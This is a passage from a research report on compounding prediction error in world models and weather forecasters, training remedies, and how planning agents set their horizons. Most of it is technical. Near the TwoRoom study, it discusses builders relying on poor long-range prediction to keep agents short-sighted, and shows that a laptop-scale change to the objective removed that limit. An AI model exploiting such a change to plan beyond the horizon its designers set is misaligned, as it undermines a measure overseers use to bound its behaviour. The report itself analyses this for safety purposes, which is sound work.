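Improving accuracy can then extend the reliable horizon suddenly. Suppose the tolerance stays at 0.1, L is 0.9, and errors grow as fast as the bound allows. With a one-step error of 0.02, the total error stays within the tolerance for six steps, then exceeds it and approaches 0.2. Halving the one-step error to 0.01 keeps the total within the tolerance forever, so the reliable horizon goes from six steps to unlimited.

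The biscuit agent's own ordering rule can have a similar effect. Suppose that each evening it orders enough to bring its stock, including deliveries on their way, back up to a target. If it underestimates sales by three packets a day, its forecast of the stock on the shelf will be about 15 packets too high after five days. The error then stops growing, because each delivery makes up for sales that the forecast missed. With a fixed daily order, the error would keep growing. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an error bound that reflects this, since its equivalent of L describes the model and the agent's policy together.

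Errors in predicted value follow the same pattern. Asadi and colleagues show that the value error is at most proportional to

γΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

provided that γL is below 1. With L = 1, this grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the case where errors add up. With L well below 1, it grows only in proportion to the horizon. With L = 1.5, the bound becomes infinite once γ reaches 2/3, an effective horizon of three steps.

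A world in which errors fade is easy to predict, but long plans may achieve little there. If each step brings any two situations closer together, it also shrinks the difference that today's action makes. For example, an unusually large biscuit order no longer affects the stock a few weeks later. Where differences grow, today's action may have large effects in the long run, but the agent can't tell whether they will be good or bad. Long plans are most useful where effects last without growing, as with the supplier's permanent discount.

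### A limit that accuracy cannot move

When errors multiply at a constant rate, an agent can extend its horizon to any length by making the initial error small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some systems the horizon has a limit, however small the initial error. In his account, small errors spread to larger scales, and the smaller the error, the faster it grows. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error therefore extends the horizon by less than the one before, and the total extension is finite.

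This is a stronger claim than ordinary chaos, which Lorenz described in 1963 with a three-equation model. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that those equations can't describe interactions between flows of different sizes, and that Lorenz had the 1969 result in mind when he gave his 1972 talk on the butterfly effect.

ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the arithmetic. Let E(k) be the energy of motion at wavenumber k, where a higher k means smaller eddies. The time that an error takes to spread to eddies of twice the size is roughly

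t(k) = k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

The total time for an error to reach the largest scale is the sum of these times over all doublings in size. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), the sum is finite when p is below 3, even for an error that starts infinitely small.

Lorenz used p = 5/3, which makes each doubling take 63% as long as the next one. If the final doubling took five days, for example, the one before would take about three days, the one before that about two, and the whole infinite series would add up to 13.5 days. A forecaster who already observes eddies a thousand times smaller than the largest ones could then extend the forecast by only about three hours by observing everything else perfectly.

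*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum whose exponent, p, is 5/3. The observed atmosphere's energy spectrum is steep at large scales (p is about 3) and becomes shallow only below about 400 km. The sum alone therefore does not establish how long the limit is for large weather systems.

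### What weather forecasters have gained

These formulas can be checked against decades of measurements from weather forecasting. Forecasters don't control the weather, so their record is evidence about prediction rather than planning. A standard test compares the forecast pattern of air pressure about five kilometres up with the pattern that later occurs, and counts the forecast as useful while the correlation stays above 0.6. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that, by this test, the best conventional forecasts were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Better satellites, faster computers and improved models had added about a day per decade.

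To estimate how much forecasts could still improve, Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's 9 km model from six starting dates, with ten slightly different versions of the starting weather each time. They did one set of runs with differences as large as forecasters' real uncertainty about the current weather, and another with differences a tenth as large. The tenfold reduction extended the forecasts by up to five days, but even runs that began almost identically bore little resemblance to each other by day 15. The main run for early January 2016 missed a cold surge in northern Europe, and another run that started from almost the same weather put extreme cold over the United States instead.

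idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024), a research news release, gives a similar estimate of four to five extra days from cutting the initial uncertainty by 80 to 90 percent. If a tenfold cut buys five days, the historical gain of a day per decade is what one would expect from cutting the initial error by about 37% each decade, though some of the gain came from better models.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran ICON, a physics-based weather model, with ten levels of initial uncertainty, from the present level down to a thousandth of it. They measured how long the forecasts took to diverge by a set amount. Down to about a tenth of the present uncertainty, cutting the uncertainty by a given proportion always added the same number of days, as it does when errors multiply at a constant rate. Below that, the gains shrank,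 and the forecast length levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Weather forecasting today is thus still in the range where errors multiply at a constant rate, and the finite limit would begin to reduce the gains only after initial uncertainty fell about tenfold.

These limits apply to a single forecast of a particular day's weather. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random error, and earlier research found some skill in such averages up to about 23 days ahead. An ice-cream shop that only needs to know whether late July will be warmer than usual may be able to rely on forecasts further ahead than a wedding planner who needs to know about one Saturday.

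### Learned forecasters and the two-week limit

Since 2022, world models learned from past weather have competed with physics-based ones. They train mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations. *GraphCast* (2022) predicts the next six hours from the two latest states of the atmosphere and feeds its output back in. Its training minimized the error accumulated over three-day rollouts, and a later system, NeuralGCM, used five-day rollouts. In forecasts of up to ten days, GraphCast beat the most accurate conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast computed each forecast in less than a minute.

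The success of current forecasting models is a reason to be careful about declaring limits. Lorenz doubted that forecasting from past data alone could work, and one estimate put the data required at 10³⁰ years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the current models learned from about 40 years of data.

However, the models have not extended useful forecasts far beyond ten days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested versions of Pangu-Weather, another learned forecaster, with different time steps. Its forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps.

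Compounding error could explain this, since the hourly version has to make 24 times as many predictions per day. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found evidence for a further cause in a simplified atmosphere with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. The networks trained on the full data behaved most like the simplified atmosphere itself, but their forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the large variables at long intervals. Leaving out the fast detail removed the route by which errors grow, while the networks still learned its average effect on everything else. A world model can therefore predict reliably further ahead by learning a smoother version of the world.

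Learned models also offer a new way to test the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 study that found errors doubling every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. If the limit is real, no starting conditions should yield a good forecast a month ahead, so they searched for some that would. They ran GraphCast from the recorded weather, compared the forecast with what happened, calculated how each starting value contributed to the error, and adjusted the values slightly to reduce it. They repeated this many times, beginning with a two-day forecast and lengthening it in stages.

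Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted conditions cut the error at day ten by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases the search covered 32 days, and those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold until day 27.5. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in weather records, and on average they strengthened a large tropical circulation that other evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates.

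The search was meant to show that good starting conditions exist. It is not a forecasting method, because it relied on knowing the weather in advance. The adjustments might also have compensated for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting the weather record. When Vonich and Hakim gave Pangu-Weather the same starting conditions, its error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

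A deeper objection is that learned models may understate how fast small errors grow. In Selz and Craig's tests, errors in Pangu-Weather and several other models grew at a constant rate however small they were at the start, which would mean that forecasts could extend indefinitely. Some models did show a limit, of about 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but it came from numerical noise, and for two of the models the noise vanished when the researchers switched to a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent probabilistic models also fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a model to run the weather backwards, and it stayed accurate for 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, where friction and mixing erase the information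 needed. If GraphCast lacks the process thought to impose the two-week limit, its ability to forecast beyond two weeks is weak evidence about whether the limit exists.

Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched real weather, not the output of another model. They think the easiest explanation is that small errors affect large weather systems only weakly. If so, the learned models are right to leave out the rapid growth of those errors.

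Their follow-up weakens that reply. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, using an efficient method called low-rank adaptation. This cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 76%, while adjusting the starting conditions cut it by 79%. A close fit to known weather therefore can't show whether the model or the starting conditions were wrong. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if those changes also improved forecasts from another model, Pangu-Weather. With this restriction, adjusting the starting conditions alone cut GraphCast's error by only 31%. They now say they are unsure whether the 30-day forecasts show that the atmosphere is more predictable than people thought.

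The two-week limit is still disputed because the evidence for it comes from flawed physics-based models. But being able to predict a month ahead would be of little use to an agent that could find the right starting conditions only after the month was over.

### Which cases favour much longer plans

The table below applies the same tenfold cut in error to each case.

| What happens to errors | Horizon before | Horizon after |
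|---|---|---|
| One error is fatal (50% success) | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| They add up, with a tolerance of 10% of total reward | 20 steps | 200 steps |
| They add up, with a fixed tolerance of 1 | 14 steps | 45 steps |
| They multiply by 1.5 at each step | 11 steps | 17 steps |
| They shrink by 10% at each step | 6 steps | No limit |
| They face a finite limit (weather) | About 10 days | Up to 15 days |

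Better models make the reliable horizon much longer when errors are fatal but independent, when errors add up but the owner's tolerance grows with the length of the plan, and when errors fade. They don't make it much longer when errors multiply quickly or when there is a finite limit to how far ahead the system can be predicted. If errors add up and the tolerance is fixed, the horizon does grow, but each further extension requires a larger improvement in the model.

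One agent may face several of these cases at once. The biscuit agent's errors about stock add up or fade, depending on how it orders. Its errors about which of two rival snacks becomes a craze may multiply, because customers copy one another. It could then plan deliveries months ahead but be unable to predict which snack people will want. A single reliable horizon for the whole agent would hide this difference, and a gain in average accuracy would not show which plans could safely be extended. People disagree about whether long-term strategy in business and politics is more like planning the deliveries or predicting the craze.

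A designer could try to find out by starting two rollouts from slightly different situations and measuring how fast they separate. This test can be misleading if it is run only inside the model. By this test, Pangu-Weather's forecasts could extend indefinitely, but they were useful for nine days when compared with real weather.

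## Training methods that extend reliable prediction, and whether planning improves with them

Developers can make rollouts reliable for longer by making each step more accurate or by changing how errors affect later steps. Standard training addresses only the accuracy of single steps. It gives the model a real situation and an action, and trains it to predict the recorded next situation as closely as possible. In a rollout, however, every situation after the first is the model's own prediction, and standard training never uses those predictions as inputs.

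### Why accurate next-step predictions can still make a bad rollout

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires bullets at three targets. Firing a bullet loses 1 point, hitting a target earns 10, and hitting it in line with its bullseye earns another 10. The bullseyes slide back and forth across the targets. The model can predict everything perfectly except which way a bullseye will move from the middle of its target, because it predicts each pixel of the next screen from the current screen alone.

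This defect makes the model with the lowest possible next-step error almost useless for planning, even though an agent can score well without ever aiming at a bullseye. The model gets the bullseyes wrong at the first step, which produces a screen unlike any that the game generates, and so unlike any in the training data. Its predictions from that screen are poor and lead to an even stranger one. After a few steps the model usually predicts that the targets have gone, so an agent relying on it would expect no reward from a bullet that takes longer than that to arrive.

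Another model of the same type makes exactly the same errors on real screens, so a test on real inputs would give the two models identical scores. But when its input is an impossible screen, this model predicts a plausible one. Its rollouts keep the targets in place and are good enough to plan with.

Talvitie also derives two limits on how far wrong the predicted value of a plan can be. Let M be the largest possible reward and T the length of the rollout. The one-step limit uses eₜ, the chance of a wrong prediction at step t when the input is real:

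2M × Σ eₜ (γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

This formula charges each mistake for everything from step t to the end, as though the rollout never recovered. The self-correction limit uses hₜ, the chance of a wrong prediction when the input is the model's own predicted state:

2M × Σ hₜ γᵗ

In the self-correction sum, a mistake adds error only at the step where it occurs. With γ = 0.95 and a 20-step rollout, a mistake that is certain to occur at the first step and is followed by a full recovery adds 0.95 to the self-correction sum and about 11.8 to the one-step sum. Talvitie proves that the self-correction limit is always at least as tight as the one-step limit if the world is deterministic and the actions in the rollout don't depend on what happens during it.

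### Training on rollouts

Hallucinated Replay, which Talvitie introduced in 2014, trains the model to recover from its own errors. It runs the game and the model side by side with the same actions. If the game is in state s₃ after three steps and the model has predicted a slightly wrong state, z₃, the method adds a training example with z₃ as the input and the real next state, s₄, as the target. The 2017 version trains a separate model for each step of the rollout and has guarantees about the agent's performance, but it requires the agent to restart its environment from chosen situations, which is easy in a game but impossible in a shop.

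The method can make an accurate model worse when the world is random. Talvitie's example is a coin that is flipped once and then stays as it landed. Half the time, a perfect model's simulated coin lands differently from the real one. The method then trains the model to predict that a coin showing tails will next show heads, or the reverse, an error it did not make before. In the biscuit shop, a rollout might contain a quiet Tuesday that leaves 40 packets on the shelf, when the real Tuesday was busy and left 10. Using Wednesday's real stock as the target would teach the model that dozens of packets can disappear overnight.

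A related remedy is the multi-step loss. Training starts from a recorded state, rolls the model forward K steps under the recorded actions, and adds up the squared errors:

loss = ‖ẑ₁ − z₁‖² + ‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖² + … + ‖ẑ_K − z_K‖²

Here ẑₖ is the model's prediction after k steps and zₖ is the recorded state. Training can adjust all the predictions together, so an early one may change to make a later one more accurate. GraphCast was trained this way on three-day rollouts. *HaM-World* adds a multi-step loss at half the weight of the ordinary next-step loss, and phases it in between 30% and 60% of the way through training. Applying the multi-step loss at full strength from the start could constrain the model too much before its next-step predictions had settled.

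Squared error is also a problem when outcomes are random, because the prediction that minimises it is their average. Suppose Saturday's sales will be 40 packets if it is sunny and 10 if it rains, with equal probability. The best prediction by squared error is 25, which will be wrong whatever the weather. If a missed sale costs 0.9 and a surplus packet costs 0.1, stocking 25 packets costs 7.5 on average, while stocking 40 costs 1.5. One-step training can have the same problem, but it matters more in long rollouts, where more of the future is uncertain.

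Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, compared one-step training of world models with training on rollouts. They used a pretrained robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into a sequence of 50 arm movements. They left the controller unchanged and trained a small network to correct its movements, mostly on rollouts from a world model. They tested three world models that differed only in their training. One learned to predict the next step from real inputs. The other two also trained on their own predictions within a sliding window of time steps. For one of these, training counted only the error at the last position in the window, and for the other it counted the error at every position.

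The table gives results on LIBERO Long, a set of long simulated tasks. Picture quality, in decibels, measures how closely images decoded from the model's predictions match the real ones. An increase of ten decibels means the squared pixel error is one tenth as large.

| Training of the world model | Picture quality after 100 steps | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Next steps from real inputs | 15.5 dB | 61.4% |
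| Own predictions, last position only | 23.8 dB | 68.0% |
| Own predictions, every position | 25.2 dB | 71.2% |

The best training cut the squared pixel error to about a ninth of its level under one-step training, and the robot's success rate rose by ten percentage points. The controller succeeded 52% of the time without a correction network, and even the weakest world model raised that by nine points. One likely reason the better predictions didn't help more is that the practice rollouts lasted at most 50 steps. In the paper's examples, the one-step model's images began to go badly wrong only around that point.

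Tang and colleagues also compared practice rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps, and found that longer ones produced better policies. They didn't find a length at which the benefit ended, and testing longer rollouts would have been difficult because the pretrained controller supplies only 50 movements at a time. Longer rollouts also had an advantage unrelated to foresight, because the only reward was for completing the task, and a short rollout that starts early may end before the task is complete. The robot has a lookahead of zero when it acts, so the result supports longer rollouts in training, not longer lookahead.

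### Lookahead after multi-step training

*HaM-World* tests looking 20 steps ahead instead of the usual 6. Its results by task show how closely the harm from the longer lookahead followed the model's prediction error. In these simulated tasks, the agent swings up a pole on a cart, makes a two-legged cheetah run, spins an object with a finger, or moves an arm to a target.

| Task | Prediction error at 20 steps | Best lookahead | Change in reward, 20 steps against 6 |
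|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 7.3 | 12 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah | 9.5 | 14 | −8.8% |
| Finger | 11.6 | 6 | −85.8% |
| Arm | 14.1 | 6 | −16.3% |

Longer lookahead helped on the two tasks with the smallest errors, as expected. But the arm task had the largest error and lost 16%, while the finger task had a smaller error and lost almost everything. The size of the error therefore only partly predicts how badly a plan will turn out.

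One reason is that a planner can choose correctly with inaccurate scores, as long as the best plan scores highest. If every score is too high by the same amount, for example, the choice doesn't change. HaM-World tested how well models rank plans in 600 situations, giving its own model and an established one, TD-MPC2, the same 64 candidate action sequences. Its model ranked the best sequence first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2 and under 2% for random guessing. Its errors in predicted reward over six steps were also less than a third as large as TD-MPC2's, so at this range the model that predicted better also chose better.

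Beyond that range, HaM-World's advantage in prediction disappeared. On the finger task, its error grew from 0.7 at three steps to 11.6 at twenty, while TD-MPC2's rose only from 3.5 to 3.9. On every task, TD-MPC2 became the more accurate model between 7 and 20 steps. The comparison is imperfect because each model's error is measured as a distance in its own internal representation. Still, HaM-World's training sequences were only eight steps long, so its multi-step loss never covered a 20-step plan. The paper does not test whether longer training sequences would lengthen the best lookahead.

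Slow error growth doesn't always make a model useful for planning. *HaM-World* describes models whose predictions for different situations converge as the rollout continues, until they become indistinguishable. Such a model's errors may stay small, but a planner can't use it to rank two plans if it predicts the same outcome for both.

### Predicting many steps in one jump

Another remedy is to make fewer, longer predictions. Pangu-Weather's forecasts stayed accurate for much longer with 24-hour steps than with hourly ones, partly because they needed fewer steps. Long steps are more complicated for agents than for weather forecasters, because what happens during a step depends on what the agent does in the meantime.

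*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the model the agent's future policy as an input, along with the current state, the first action and a discount factor γ. The model outputs a sample of the state at a random future time, chosen by stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the average jump is 100 steps. Averaging the reward over many samples and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) gives the discounted total reward, so the planner can evaluate a policy without simulating it step by step.

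The model doesn't need recordings of what happens 100 steps after each action. It learns from single recorded steps, using the relation

m(s, a) = (1 − γ) P(s, a) + γ m(s′, a′)

where m is the distribution of the state at the end of the jump, P is the distribution of the next state s′, and a′ is the policy's action there. The formula averages over the possible s′ and a′. In words, the jump ends at the next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise it continues from there. With γ = 0.995, the model's own predictions therefore supply 99.5% of what it learns from. Jumping removes the chain of errors from planning, but it brings a similar problem into training, where a wrong long-range prediction can become the target for another.

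Farebrother and colleagues added a consistency objective, which builds long jumps out of shorter ones that the model predicts more accurately. They applied it to only an eighth or a quarter of each training batch, because errors in the short jumps can carry over into the long ones. At an effective horizon of 200 steps, the objective brought predicted states closer to the real ones on every task they tested. The error fell most, by 28%, for a simulated four-legged robot in a giant maze. The model trained without the objective more often predicted that this robot would pass through walls. On tasks where a robot arm moves cubes, the error fell by 2% to 8%.

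Planning success rose by only about 5% in relative terms, which would turn a success rate of 60% into 63%. The planner chained jumps of 50 to 100 steps on average, and at that range the old model was already accurate enough to rank the plans correctly. Most of the improvement in accuracy was at longer ranges than the planner used. Farebrother and colleagues expect a larger benefit on longer tasks, but this experiment does not measure it.

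Planning in jumps made much more difference than the extra accuracy. On the longer tasks, the jumpy planner did about three times as well on average as one that used a one-step model of the same architecture to plan action by action. It also did 89% better than a planner that used the same jumpy model to choose a single policy for the rest of the task. In the giant maze, the best available policy reached 42% of goals when it worked alone and 79% when the planner gave it a series of intermediate destinations.

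That gain depended on which policies the planner had to combine. With three of the five kinds the researchers tried, success in the giant maze never rose above 3%, however the planner arranged them. A model that predicts in jumps also discards the order of events. A shop owner could use one to estimate average profit over the next quarter under a given restocking rule, but not the chance that the shop would run out of cash in some week of that quarter.

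### Planning through subgoals

The maze planner uses hierarchical planning, in which one part of the agent chooses a series of subgoals and another works out how to reach each one. The biscuit agent might plan to clear its old stock by Friday, qualify for the supplier's discount by the end of the month and fill the storeroom before Christmas, leaving each evening's order to a simpler rule.

Planning with subgoals instead of individual actions greatly reduces the number of plans to consider. An agent with two possible actions at each of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ sequences to choose from, or about 10³⁰. If it instead chooses five subgoals in order from a list of 20, allowing repeats, it has 3.2 million. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that this change in the unit of planning, rather than longer rollouts, makes long-range planning feasible. The high-level part of the agent optimises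 the choice of subgoals using predictions of where each will lead, and the low-level part is trained to carry them out.

The weak point of planning with subgoals is that the agent may be unable to reach one. For example, a high-level model may predict that the storeroom will be full by December when no sequence of orders could fill it in time. The paper warns that hierarchy makes such mistakes worse if nobody has checked the high-level predictions against what the agent really achieves. A more powerful search increases the danger because it is better at finding plans with high predicted value, including those the model overestimates. The paper suggests measuring the gap between a plan's predicted and real value over a given horizon, but reports no experiment that does so.

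Farebrother and colleagues compared their planner with HIQL and SHARSA, two methods that learn during training which subgoals to choose. In a task with four cubes, the planner succeeded 67% of the time, SHARSA 9% and HIQL 0%. In the giant maze, the planner succeeded 79% of the time, SHARSA 56% and HIQL 65%. Using a predictive model to choose new subgoals each time worked better than relying on choices learned during training, at least on these tasks. The comparison does not show how a world model that is itself hierarchical would perform.

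### More varied data

Better training can't supply experience that the data lack. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* proposes starting with video from the open internet, which covers far more situations than any robot laboratory could record. Builders would filter and label the video, then finish training with a small set of recordings from the robot's own task. Even with the same learning objective, the model would benefit because fewer situations would be wholly new to it. The paper asserts as a premise, without testing it, that the diversity of the data sets the limit on how well a model can generalise for a fixed architecture and amount of computation.

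Some errors would remain no matter how much data was used for training. The Shooter model, for example, sees only the current screen and would also need the previous one. The paper points out that physical systems change over time and that the most important events, such as rare safety failures, may never appear in a stored dataset.

Correcting how a model is trained can also improve its predictions without new data. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* describes an attempt to rebuild LeWorldModel, a world model that turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts how they will change. The first version performed poorly because each prediction covered five movements but the model received only one of them. Supplying all five and correcting the scaling of images and actions cut the prediction loss on unseen recordings to about a thirty-sixth of its earlier level,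 but the corrected model was worse at reaching distant goals.

### A planning failure that better prediction did not fix

The test used TwoRoom, where a dot moves around two rooms joined by a door. The planner compared hundreds of possible action sequences, simulating 25 steps ahead, and then planned again. It tried to minimise the squared distance between two sets of 192 numbers, one predicted for the end of its plan and the other representing a picture of the goal.

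The table compares three versions of the model, with 50 attempts in each cell. An error of 1 means the model did no better than assuming nothing moves. Near goals were 25 steps away and far goals 100, with 150 steps allowed to reach the far ones.

| Model | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rebuilt version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
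| Corrected rebuilt version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

More accurate models always planned better for near goals, but the least accurate model, an early version, did best by a wide margin for far goals. With a limit of 50 steps, the two more accurate models finished further from the far goals on average than an agent that moved at random, although they reached some of those goals and the random agent reached none. Tripling the limit raised the early version's success rate from 54% to 80% but barely helped the other two, which suggests that they were heading the wrong way rather than running out of time.

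The paper concludes that one-step error is an unreliable way to choose a model for long-range planning. It suggests that accurate models might lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but does not test this. It notes that the two models that failed received three frames of context while the successful one received a single frame, so context length could explain the difference.

Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), gives a different explanation. Singh first checked whether the corrected model's predictions broke down at long range and found that they didn't. Even 75 steps ahead, the error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved, and the planner never used predictions beyond 25 steps.

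The fault was in the quantity the planner minimised. Singh compared the distance between pairs of positions in the arena with the distance between their 192-number representations. For positions less than 20 units apart, the average representation distance was 15.9. It rose to 20.6 for positions 80 to 100 units apart, then levelled off and eventually fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. From far away, the planner could therefore lower its score by moving the dot away from the goal. In 26 of the corrected model's 37 failures, the dot finished further from the goal than it started.

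The representations did contain the dot's position, and a linear formula could recover it with an average error of about 1.7 units. Singh kept the model and the 25-step lookahead unchanged but changed what the planner minimised. One version minimised the straight-line distance between the recovered positions. The other minimised an estimate of the number of steps between two images, which a small network had learned from the order of frames in recordings. The table shows the share of far goals reached.

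| Quantity minimised | Corrected version | Original developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between representations | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated steps remaining | 98% | 34% |

The estimate of steps worked best with the corrected model because it accounted for the wall. For positions the same distance apart, the estimate was 24% higher when the wall stood between them. Straight-line distance ignores the wall, and the original measure was slightly lower when the wall was in the way.

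With the developers' less accurate model, the ranking of the two replacements reversed. The small network had been trained on real images, but during planning it received the model's predictions, which raised its error by 74%. With the corrected model, the error rose by only 3%. Training the network on predictions as well reduced the 74% increase to 11%, and the 34% in the table was measured after this change. This is the same problem as in Shooter, but it affects the part of the system that judges plans instead of the part that makes predictions.

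The follow-up largely resolves the conflict between accuracy and planning. Under either replacement, the more accurate model reached more of the far goals, so better prediction helped once the planner had a sensible target. Under the original objective, the order of long-range success across four models matched the quality of the distance measure. Singh also claims that this order was the reverse of the order of accuracy, but the figures don't quite support that. One of the four models has no reported one-step error, and of the other three, the one with the middle accuracy did worst.

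The evidence is still narrow because it comes from one very simple environment, with one training run per model, and Singh tried the replacements on only two of the models. The follow-up also doesn't explain why the corrected model represents distance so badly. The uncorrected model reached 66% of far goals, but its context is listed as one frame in one paper and three in the other.

The agent's lookahead did not change, and this matters as much to the argument about short-sighted agents as the improved score. The agent went from usually failing to almost always succeeding at goals four times as far away as it could simulate, because its new objective included an estimate of the steps beyond the end of the plan. Singh made the change on a laptop without retraining the world model. A builder who relies on poor long-range performance to keep an agent short-sighted should therefore not assume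 that the world model causes the limitation, or that the limitation will last until someone builds a better model.

### How the useful horizon grows with data and model size

None of these 2026 studies measures how the best lookahead changes as a world model gets larger or learns from more data. *HaM-World* varied the lookahead but kept the model's size and training fixed. Farebrother and colleagues changed the training objective, and Tang and colleagues changed the training method and the length of practice rollouts. Jiang and colleagues did find that the best planning horizon rose with the amount of data, but their worlds had ten states and their models were tables of counts. It is plausible that the same holds for large neural networks, but these experiments don't establish it.

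A direct test would train the same kind of model on, say, 100,000, one million and ten million steps of experience, and find the best lookahead for each. Longer plans are harder to find, so the test would need to search for them more thoroughly. It would also need to check that the objective still distinguished good plans from bad ones at long range. In TwoRoom, an experimenter who skipped that check would have concluded that better prediction made long-range planning worse.

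## How planning agents set their horizon

Even if such a test showed that the best lookahead rises as world models improve, agents would plan further ahead only if something lengthened their horizon, which is the third premise of the argument from prediction error. In some agents, a person sets the horizon by hand. In others, an algorithm recalculates it in each situation. Some agents that look short-sighted have no horizon setting at all.

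### Horizons that designers fix

A designer can measure a model's errors once and choose a fixed horizon. *DWM-RO* (2025), a control system for networks that combine satellites with ground stations, takes this approach. Its designers compared the model's predictions with actual outcomes over rollouts of various lengths and settled on five steps, because the error climbed steadily beyond that. They would probably have chosen a longer horizon with a better model, but the horizon won't change until someone repeats the measurement.

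Prediction error often only partly explains the choice of horizon. *WIMLE* (2026), a method that trains simulated robots partly on imagined experience, sets the rollout length for each task by trial, starting with one or two steps for easy tasks and eight for hard ones. It never goes above eight, partly to keep the rollouts fast and partly because longer ones brought diminishing returns, although training stayed stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps on a task where a humanoid robot has to clear hurdles. A more accurate model would therefore give little reason to raise this limit.

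Some designers decide in advance how the planning horizon will grow. *Learning a model is paramount for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a schedule that keeps rollouts short while data are scarce and lengthens them as training goes on. Such a schedule relies on a guess about how fast the model will improve, and it keeps lengthening the rollouts even if the guess is wrong.

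Better models can also make an agent more capable without extending its lookahead. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained agents on 104 simulated control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters, the settings designers choose before training. They also trained a single agent with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks, and found that performance rose with model size and the amount of data. *Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation* (2026) points out that the standard version of TD-MPC2 has a fixed planning horizon. A larger model therefore does not by itself make the agent simulate further ahead.

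### Horizons that follow the model's estimated error

The third premise is most plausible for agents that adjust their own rollouts. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a way to learn where its model goes wrong. At each recorded step, the method measures the distance W between the next state that the model predicted and the one that occurred. It then estimates the total error over a rollout of h steps from state s:

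E(s, h) = W(s) + γE(s′, h − 1)

Here s′ is the next state, and E is zero when h is zero. E has the same form as a value function, with prediction error in place of reward, so the agent can learn it from the same stored experience it uses to learn values. Xiao and colleagues prove that the error in a rollout's predicted value is at most proportional to E.

The agent estimates the value of a situation using every rollout length from zero to a maximum, which was five steps in the main tests, and takes a weighted average of the results. Each length's weight is proportional to exp(−E/τ), where E is the model's total error over that many steps and τ was 0.01. If the model's error is 0.01 at every step, the average length is about 0.6 steps. Cutting the error to 0.001 raises the average to about 2.2 steps without anyone changing a setting. But even a perfect model gives an average of only 2.5, because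 all six lengths then count equally, so the designer's choice of maximum still limits how far ahead the agent plans.

Xiao and colleagues tested this in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three of them and produced random positions in the fourth. The agent learned to use rollouts only in the three rooms where the model was perfect. It found the goal reliably and learned faster than an agent with no model, while an agent that always used five-step rollouts never settled on a good policy. When the agent had to learn its model during training, the method failed to beat the simpler ones. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of estimating the error of a model that keeps changing. The method beat the simpler ones only when they also trained the model on just the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors.

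The discount factor in the maze stayed at 0.98 throughout, which gives an effective horizon of 50 steps. The agent used the adaptive rollouts only to train its value function and simulated nothing when it acted. Greater model accuracy therefore lengthened neither the agent's lookahead nor its objective horizon.

Later algorithms allow much longer rollouts. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) separate uncertainty due to randomness in the world from uncertainty due to lack of data. Their algorithm adds up the uncertainty due to lack of data along a rollout and stops when either a single step or the running total passes a threshold. On a simulated hopping robot, its rollouts ran for up to 100 steps, the most the test allowed. An older method with a fixed schedule used 11 steps, and an adaptive method with a cap used at most 10.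 The longer rollouts also matched the real data more closely.

More data did not always lengthen rollouts, however. On a four-legged robot, the average rollout became shorter during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted its earliest data and then generalised poorly. On a humanoid robot, learning became unstable, probably because the agent's value function overfitted.

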